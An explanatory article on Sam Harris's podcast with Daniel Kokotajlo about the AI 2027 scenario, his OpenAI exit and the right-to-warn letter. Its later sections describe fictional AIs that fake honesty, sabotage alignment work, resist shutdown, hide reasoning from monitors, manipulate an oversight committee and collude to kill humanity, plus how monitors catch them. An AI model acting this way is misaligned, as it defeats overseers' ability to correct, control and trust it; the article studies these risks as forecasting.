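# Sam Harris and Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027: the Making Sense episode "Countdown to Superintelligence"

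## What is the episode, and why did Kokotajlo leave OpenAI?

Sam Harris, an American author and neuroscientist, published "Countdown to Superintelligence", episode 420 of his podcast *Making Sense*, on 12 June 2025. His guest is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Kokotajlo is the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill everyone. Harris and Kokotajlo discuss how seriously to take the scenario.

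*Countdown to Superintelligence* (2025), the episode's page, lists the topics as the predictions in AI 2027, the alignment problem, what an intelligence explosion is likely to look like, the capacity of language models to deceive on purpose, the economic effects of recent AI, safety testing, government regulation, AI coding, and how people will recognise a superintelligent AI. Most of the episode is for subscribers only. The free preview on Substack stops after about 20 minutes, in the middle of Kokotajlo's answer about deceptive behaviour in AI models and before the discussion of safety testing, regulation, AI coding and how to recognise superintelligence. The nearest public substitute is Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat four weeks earlier, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), which covers many of the same topics.

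### The terms

Kokotajlo describes the alignment problem to Harris as making AIs reliably do what people want and have the traits people want, such as honesty. The problem arises because companies train AIs instead of programming them line by line, so nobody writes in their goals. Kokotajlo told Douthat that there is probably no "goal slot" inside an AI that an engineer could read or edit. Any goals a system has come from what its training rewarded. He compared it to a call-centre worker, who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever the pay depends on. Training for honesty has the same problem, since trainers can penalise only the lies they catch. The consequences of failure are usually minor with a chatbot, but Kokotajlo is concerned about the consequences with a superintelligence.

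He uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and also faster and cheaper. An AI that was better than every mathematician but could not run a company would not qualify.

AI takeoff is the sharp acceleration of AI research that Kokotajlo expects once AIs do that research themselves. At the time of the episode, he expected this to happen around 2028. AIs find better ways of making AIs, the resulting AIs are better researchers, and the next round goes faster. This is also called an intelligence explosion, an idea that Harris credits to the mathematician I. J. Good and dates to the 1950s, though the standard source is Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good argues there that a machine far surpassing any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines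 is an intellectual activity, and that the new machine could design a better one again.

Kokotajlo's version starts with less capable AIs than Good's, which begins with a machine that already beats people at everything. Kokotajlo expects research to speed up once AIs can do the programming, and again once they can do the rest of the research. Superintelligence comes at the end of this process. AI 2027 therefore has AIs take over coding first and plumbers' jobs late.

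### A forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and worked on forecasting before he joined OpenAI. In August 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he posted an essay called *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. He had meant to keep going until the story reached its end, but he stopped at 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce a forecast from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

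Much of it held up. In the essay, companies turn their text predictors into chatbots in 2022. In 2023 the excitement is enormous, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue is high enough to earn that back within a year or so. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls. By 2025 developers have lost interest in making models bigger and want them to run longer before they answer, in what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", groups of models that call on one another and check one another's work. Developers now call these agent frameworks. In 2026 AI assistants begin to do serious economic work. Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* went through the essay with him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

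Kokotajlo's largest miss was on propaganda. He expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to grow until, by 2026, the internet had split into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. He conceded to Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he also thinks outsiders have no good way to measure how bots affect public opinion. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they ran late and the shortage got worse. Other events came earlier than he predicted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, American chip controls, which he expected in mid-2024, arrived in late 2022, and an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, when he had expected it in 2025.

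The Diplomacy error involved the training method as well as the date. Kokotajlo predicted capable agents in roughly the right year, but he thought developers would get them by training language models to play games. Developers instead trained the models on mathematics, coding and web-research problems. He was also too cautious in places. In the essay's 2024, models that write notes to themselves still lapse into gibberish, while in the real 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned usefully at length before answering.

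The record is strong, but the people grading it include Kokotajlo himself and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote AI 2027 with him. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. More important for Harris's purposes, the 2021 essay ends before any takeoff. It tests how well Kokotajlo could guess the next product from the current one, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens once AIs do the research, which is what AI 2027 depends on.

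### Leaving OpenAI

Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance team, where he made forecasts and policy recommendations, and resigned in April 2024, as Gizmodo reported. He tells Harris he left because he gradually came to believe that the company was not preparing for what it was trying to build, and that he could not change its course from inside. He names no single event as the cause. He had written on the forum LessWrong that he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly anything a person can).

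Kokotajlo was more specific with Douthat. He thought OpenAI was not on track to work out how to control superintelligences or to put them under democratic control, and that without democratic control, whoever ran the company could end up with something like a dictatorship. These were judgements about how people would behave in a situation that had not yet come up, so an outsider in 2024 could do little to check them. The contract OpenAI gave him as he left was easier to check.

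The journalist Kelsey Piper described that contract in Vox on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. The contract barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay, often worth millions of dollars. Nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted for a follow-up in Vox called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

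Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had no particular criticism in mind, but he wanted to stay free to make one later. He expected to lose his equity, which he roughly estimated at no less than 85% of his family's net worth. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

Piper's article appeared just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, had resigned. Leike had said publicly that the company was drifting away from safety. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. A day later Sam Altman, the chief executive, confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated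 from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before.

Piper then obtained documents that fit this account poorly. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, and those papers contain clauses to the same effect. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign and pushed back when they asked for time to find a lawyer. When one former employee held out, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude him from the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept equity he could not turn into money, and OpenAI could have said truthfully that it had taken nothing back.

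Altman's signature does not settle what he knew, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. OpenAI did not answer Piper's question about the contradiction. A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, had accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

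OpenAI dropped the policy within the month. Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to its former employees to say it was removing the ban on criticism from its exit papers and releasing people who had already signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI told Vox that the old language did not reflect its values and that it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing it only now. It was vaguer about share sales. A spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they went to work, and that the company did not expect this to change.

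Kokotajlo kept his equity because of the public row. In its message of 23 May, OpenAI stated that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not people had signed, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Many retellings get this wrong, including Shortform's summary of this episode, *Countdown to Superintelligence*, which says he forfeited all of it. The mistake is understandable, because Piper's first article reported that he had had to surrender the money. Kokotajlo also believed this in the spring of 2024, and he made his decision expecting to lose the equity.

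### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

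The signatories pointed out that AI companies knew things nobody else did about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked, and how large the risks were. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold a company to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from talking. Whistleblower laws helped little, because they mostly covered illegal acts and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

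They asked companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism through people's vested pay;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

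OpenAI had conceded most of the first demand twelve days earlier. The last demand is the biggest, since it requires a company to tolerate leaks. The signatories softened it by accepting that employees should first try a proper anonymous channel once one exists.

A week before the letter, VentureBeat reported, OpenAI announced that it had begun training its next frontier model and had formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. The letter's signatories, however, wrote that they did not believe a company's own governance could offset its financial incentive to avoid oversight. Kokotajlo had reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI before leaving.

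Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a research group he runs as executive director, where he returned to the method of the 2021 essay. He and his co-authors, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. It runs to about 50 pages, goes year by year and then month by month, and unlike the 2021 essay continues into the takeoff. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that each step was the team's best guess at what would most likely follow the one before.

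## How does AI 2027 get from clumsy assistants to a superhuman AI researcher?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had written his 2021 essay. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and began again. While writing, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis as companies and governments, and gathered comments from over 100 people.

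AI 2027 describes faster progress than most of its authors expected. When it came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median estimate had slipped to 2028. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that people read it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

The details are even less likely. Lifland explained why they are hard to choose in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, even though it has about a two in three chance of happening within three years. Lifland and his coauthors therefore tried not to make the story too calm, and accepted that many of its details would turn out wrong.

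Kokotajlo and his coauthors trust their forecast up to the end of 2026 much more than the rest. For those two years they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AIs in the scenario do enough research to make progress faster than those trends, and the team had no data on how much faster. Over that year the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything. The team thinks this could plausibly take five times as long, or a fifth as long.

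### From unreliable agents to Agent-1

In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a meal or add up a month's spending. The agents bungle many tasks, the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, and few people use them. Programmers get more out of specialised coding agents, which take instructions over a chat channel and sometimes save days of work.

OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company, builds its next model, Agent-1, primarily to be good at AI research. A company that automates its own research can get further ahead of its American rivals and China. OpenBrain also trains Agent-1 to follow the Spec, the company's document of goals and rules. The training seems to work, but the model may have learned to be honest only where someone might check.

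By early 2026, Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and solves well-defined coding problems very quickly, but it does badly at long tasks, even simple ones. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

China's leaders commit to the AI race in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary makes the Chinese companies pool their research and builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which receives over 80% of the country's new AI chips. Chinese intelligence also plans to steal a model from OpenBrain. It expects only one chance, so it has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

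AI starts taking jobs in late 2026, when OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. Junior programmers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. The stock market rises 30% over the year, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington.

### The progress multiplier

The speed of everything that follows depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, define it by comparing weeks. If one week with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without any AI from after 2024, the multiplier is 5. OpenBrain's multiplier grows more than thirtyfold in under two years:

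| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. Normally, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI researchers make the algorithms improve faster, but they don't make chips arrive any sooner.

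In June 2027 the multiplier is 10, so OpenBrain makes ten months of algorithmic progress every month. If a normal month brings one unit of AI progress, half from algorithms and half from computing power, then algorithms now bring 10 × 0.5 = 5 units a month and computing power still brings 0.5, for a total of 5.5. AI 2027 puts the overall gain at about fivefold.

The multiplier is also relative to the normal pace of research, and ideas can run out. Suppose researchers normally halve the cost of training a certain model every year. With a multiplier of 100, they would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before they reached a plateau. In the team's original model of the years before automated coding, doubling the multiplier doubled the pace of progress. Lifland told AXRP that this was wrong because the model left out how each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

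For the months after automated coding, the team used a different method that avoids the mistake. They estimated how long OpenBrain's human staff would need to get from one level of AI to the next on their own, then shortened that time using a speed multiplier that rises along the way. Getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would probably take people about four years, but in the scenario it takes OpenBrain about four months. The final step to superintelligence would take people 95 years, but takes OpenBrain two months.

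These figures are very uncertain. The 80% range for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put superintelligence anywhere between June 2027 and some time after 2100. Their arithmetic makes the assumptions easy to inspect, but they later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

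### Agent-2 and Agent-3

OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously, updating its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) every day. By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments. But its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run, is no better than that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

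The safety team finds that an escaped copy of Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers and keep itself running, though the tests do not show whether it would try. OpenBrain decides to keep the model in-house. About 200 of its researchers, 50 American officials and China's spies know what Agent-2 can do.

In February China steals Agent-2's weights. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. The United States and China both move forces around Taiwan. From then on China is close behind, and anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to explain why DeepCent would not overtake the company.

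Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One is a cycle in which the model uses a lot of computing power to solve a hard problem, learns to reach the same answer with less, and moves on to harder problems. The other lets the model think without writing its thoughts down in words. Together they produce Agent-3, a superhuman coder that does the coding work of the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

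This workforce makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. Besides coding, researchers have to choose experiments, wait for them to run on a limited supply of chips, and work out what the results mean. If coding becomes 100 times faster, these other steps still take nearly as long as before, and each additional coder adds less.

Abundant coding can still stretch the supply of chips, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guess at how much:

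- giving one team most of the chips at a time, with its next experiment ready as soon as the last one ends, speeds research up by 1.5 to 3 times;
- running smaller experiments where possible adds a factor of 1.2 to 2;
- catching bugs and stopping failed runs early adds another 1.2 to 2;
- testing more things in each experiment adds 1.1 to 1.5;
- using identical copies, which share blind spots, may cost up to a fifth of the gain.

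These multiply to about 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 for a superhuman coder, and the scenario has 4 in March.

The figure of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments, was harder to reach. The same item-by-item method gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They then imagined OpenBrain's staff working 30 times faster on the same chips. Each person would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking, which they guessed would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, or about 7 times the original pace (30 × 0.22). They multiplied this by 3 for the extra workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because the workers are copies of one another. This gave 26, and a third method gave 24.

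The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the second and third methods both use the 2.5 factor, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 22% is extrapolated from informal polls, including one poll of six AI safety researchers.

By June most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The best researchers still have better taste than Agent-3 in some respects, and without people the research would go half as fast. In July the other American companies reach roughly the level OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini to the public, a model that costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers. Outside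 testers find that, with some retraining, Agent-3-mini could help amateurs make a biological weapon. Only a quarter of the public approves of OpenBrain.

In August, the White House realizes how fast the research is going. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, while DeepCent's is 10 and the company is two months behind. Officials draw up plans to hand rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain and, as a last resort, to bomb those in China. American diplomats consider what an arms-control treaty for AI might look like, but China's overtures lead nowhere.

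The scenario gives OpenBrain a commanding lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that a close race looked more likely by publication, but that the team kept the large lead because changing it would have affected the whole story. This simplification matters because, with several companies close together, the public would probably see new models sooner, and no single AI would be so indispensable.

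### How Agent-4 goes wrong

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. One copy working at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. They make a year's algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4's problems start in Agent-3's training. OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. It then trains the model mainly to succeed at long, difficult tasks, and to a lesser extent to be honest. Graders can tell whether an answer is honest only on well-defined machine-learning problems, so on other tasks they also reward answers that merely look honest. A model that reports a failed experiment may score worse than one that makes its results look exciting. As honesty training continues, Agent-3 fabricates less data, but OpenBrain cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better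 at lying.

*AI 2027* describes several ways this pressure could change a model's goals. The meaning of "honest" may loosen until convenient wording no longer counts as a lie. The model may also start collecting information and resources because they help it be a good assistant. Reasoning through that purpose every time uses computing power, so training gradually removes the step, and the model continues collecting as an end in itself.

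Agent-3 ends up doing what looks good to OpenBrain, but it does not plot against the company. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much heavier training, with copies of both models grading it. It ends up with the goals of continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down, and it understands that OpenBrain wants something else. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who puts up with regulations only as far as he has to.

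Lifland said there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have goals of roughly this kind. The team discussed what the AIs would want at each stage at a whiteboard, and Lifland told AXRP that the story probably included misalignment because most of the team already expected it. The scenario is therefore useful for showing how training could go wrong, but it adds little evidence that it will go wrong.

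OpenBrain might have noticed the change earlier if it could still read its models' thoughts. A model that uses a chain of thought writes out its reasoning as text, and each token (a word or part of one) carries about 17 bits of information. From Agent-3 on, OpenBrain's models feed thousands of internal numbers straight back into themselves, which could carry over 1,000 times as much. People cannot read these numbers, so researchers have to ask the model what it was thinking, which is little help if the model is lying. Agent-3 is supposed to help monitor Agent-4, but Agent-4's thoughts are as unreadable to Agent-3 as Agent-3's are to people.

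AI 2027 said in April 2025 that, as far as its authors knew, no leading company used this technique in its best models. It suggested that the technique probably slowed training too much for what it gained, and predicted that this would change by April 2027. It also said that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

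Agent-4 does not try to escape. Lifland explains that it would find few spare chips outside and might get caught, while inside the company people will trust it with more and more decisions, and eventually the government will too. Agent-4 will also design its successor, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself instead of the Spec. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

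OpenBrain catches Agent-4's scheming through an odd test result. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so it is probably disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work, though the probes sometimes raise false alarms. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say it is very plausible that a real company would miss such scheming.

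The safety team presents the evidence in a memo and asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. OpenBrain had pushed out staff with AI safety sympathies in May to prevent such a leak. In their 2024 letter, Kokotajlo and his co-signatories had asked companies to renounce this sort of retaliation.

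Congress sends out subpoenas, and foreign governments call for a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the case against Agent-4 is unproven and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while the work continues at nearly full speed. The committee's vote decides which of the two endings follows.

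### Jobs and the stock market

Kokotajlo tells Harris that the decisive choices come before the economy visibly changes. In the scenario, the committee votes before there is mass unemployment. In October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones. Unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year, still well within its historical range, and economists disagree about the effects. Labour statistics lag behind OpenBrain's capabilities because the company uses its best models for its own research and sells weaker ones later.

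Harris raises a related worry that markets can boom while people lose their economic value. It comes from "The Intelligence Curse", an essay that compares advanced AI to oil. A government funded by oil does not depend on educated, productive taxpayers, and often neglects them. If companies and governments earned their money from AI instead of from people's work, they would have less reason to pay people or invest in them, even while share prices rose. This outcome is not inevitable. Norway spread its oil wealth widely, but it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found the oil. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House points to a historic stock-market boom in August 2027 while it pays for job training and unemployment insurance.

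In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. This gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

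A policy brief by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT came out only that November. The pattern resembles late 2026 in the scenario, when junior programmers struggle and people who can manage AIs do well. Harris worries about people in general losing their economic value, but the payroll records do not show that happening to experienced workers.

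## How do the race and slowdown endings differ?

Harris tells Kokotajlo that the step from today's chatbots to human extinction will seem counterintuitive to many people. The free preview ends before Kokotajlo gets to it, but *AI 2027* sets it out in detail. In the scenario's worse ending, people give an AI more and more power because it is useful to them. They lose the ability to stop it more than two years before it attacks.

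The two endings split at the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027. In both, the committee has the same circumstantial evidence against Agent-4, and DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

### The race ending

OpenBrain amends the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 is more careful, but its goals have not changed, and it continues with its plan to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. This gives Agent-4 its own alignment problem. Its drives conflict, and it is not sure which of them are its real goals. It therefore gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. When OpenBrain's staff ask about this work, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing answers, because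 they might learn from clear ones how to align Agent-4.

Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain in November. The company monitors it with older models, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 makes sure the Oversight Committee sees no evidence that would alarm it. Agent-5 also offers things the committee wants, such as very profitable products and untraceable cyberattacks on China, and the committee gives it more freedom.

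China then asks for a pause. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader fears both American power and misaligned AI. He offers unprecedented concessions, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

By December 2027 almost everyone with access to Agent-5, including cabinet officials and military leaders, talks to it for hours a day. It influences them through ordinary lobbying and office politics. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately avoid giving it any power to hypnotise people, and they think the story would still work if it were only as good at lobbying and office politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the step Harris asks about less strange. Many important people already believe the AI is trustworthy, and they have a rival to beat, so Agent-5 only has to keep them from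 changing their minds. It might be able to seize power openly in December, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. That month is probably the last in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

The next two years look like a success. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, and governments that take its advice look after displaced workers so well that people are happy to be replaced. People mock the researchers who predicted disaster. Meanwhile, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI tells Beijing the same thing about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct the building of robot factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month and use most of their capacity to expand production.

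Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that a fully robotic economy of this kind would double in size in about a year. They point out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less time. But a car factory doesn't make more car factories, and they concede that the growth rate is very hard to predict.

In 2029 the United States and China agree to end the arms race. The central term, proposed by their AIs, is that both countries will replace those AIs with one new model, Consensus-1, built to want both nations to flourish. But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, with goals somewhat different from Agent-5's, and the two have designed Consensus-1 as a compromise between their own aims. For a while people enjoy a luxurious basic income and cures for most diseases. Then the robot economy runs out of room, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills humanity because people are in the way. It acts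 out of indifference, since Agent-4 cared about what humans want roughly as much as most humans care about what insects want, and its successors inherited its goals.

### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the vote goes the other way, and OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory. The half a million copies have to message one another in English, which weaker models can read. Many have to invent new lies to protect old ones, and the alignment team collects the new lies to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five.

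The researchers then take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each one about the same past research. Every version claims that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but under detailed follow-up questions they contradict one another. The team works out that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to read an AI's thinking from its internal workings, and that it was hiding this so it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

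Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, and OpenBrain does not train those thoughts to look nice. As a result, Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same behaviour as before, but people can read any plot it starts to form. They can also try different training methods and see from its thoughts which goals each one produces. By January 2028 this gives them Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable. Safer-3 thinks in a form that Safer-2 can follow but people cannot. It then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, which arrives in April 2028.

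In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so the slowdown delays it by only about four months. That delay still uses up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To regain the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

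The delay does not remove the danger either. AIs write most of the tests Safer-4 must pass and most of the argument that it is safe. Some people beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, though nobody at the company could have been sure.

DeepCent has skipped most of this work, and its model is misaligned. In July 2028 the model secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space and DeepCent's model would get the rest, and DeepCent's model would betray China in return for a slightly larger share. They agree to build Consensus-1 to enforce these terms under cover of a peace treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent's model tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both countries start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs.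 Around 2030 a bloodless coup planned by the AIs brings down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

### Who controls the AI?

In both endings, China's AI betrays China, and the two countries' AIs make a private deal behind the public treaty. The outcome for humanity depends on whether the American AI is aligned. In the slowdown ending it is, so one party to the deal is trying to keep people alive. In the race ending it isn't, and Consensus-1 enforces a deal in which no one represents humans, so more effective enforcement leaves people worse off. A treaty therefore can't make up for a failure of alignment once both countries have handed negotiation and verification to their AIs.

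An aligned AI still has to take orders from someone, and in the slowdown ending a few of the people running the merged project fantasise about taking over the world. An executive could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to him, and those AIs could train their successors the same way until they ran the government and the army. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. To prevent such a takeover, its rules require the full committee to approve any change to the Spec and let members read one another's conversations with the AIs.

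These rules protect the members from one another much more than they protect the public from the committee. In the 2028 election the committee gives both parties the same access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle, but it could have chosen otherwise. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can equally imagine the committee later surrendering its power to Congress or using the AIs to end democracy, and they leave the question open.

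They do not recommend this path, though they think slowing down is the better vote. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then asked what would most likely have kept humans in control from the same starting point. Their own proposal is far slower than anything in the scenario. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

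### Does the slowdown depend on luck?

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Harms already expected roughly the disaster the race ending describes, so his agreement adds little. His objections to the slowdown are more useful because they concern particular steps.

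Harms doubts that Agent-4 would let people shut it down, as it does in the slowdown ending. He expects that a model this capable would have read AI 2027, seen that the committee might vote against it, and escaped from its data centres as a precaution. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. He thinks leaders who are used to managing people would ask for better oversight when they needed an AI with a different kind of mind.

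Harms expects that if one country rolls back its models, it will fall behind the other. He thinks that if both paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to other countries. To him, only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and he considers that extremely hard to achieve.

Harms is also uneasy about how OpenBrain uses readable thoughts. He approves of its decision not to train Safer-1's thoughts directly. But if a company keeps choosing the models whose thoughts look safe, it will also favour models that hide unsafe thoughts. The slowdown ending depends on that pressure staying weak for as long as people rely on reading the models' thoughts.

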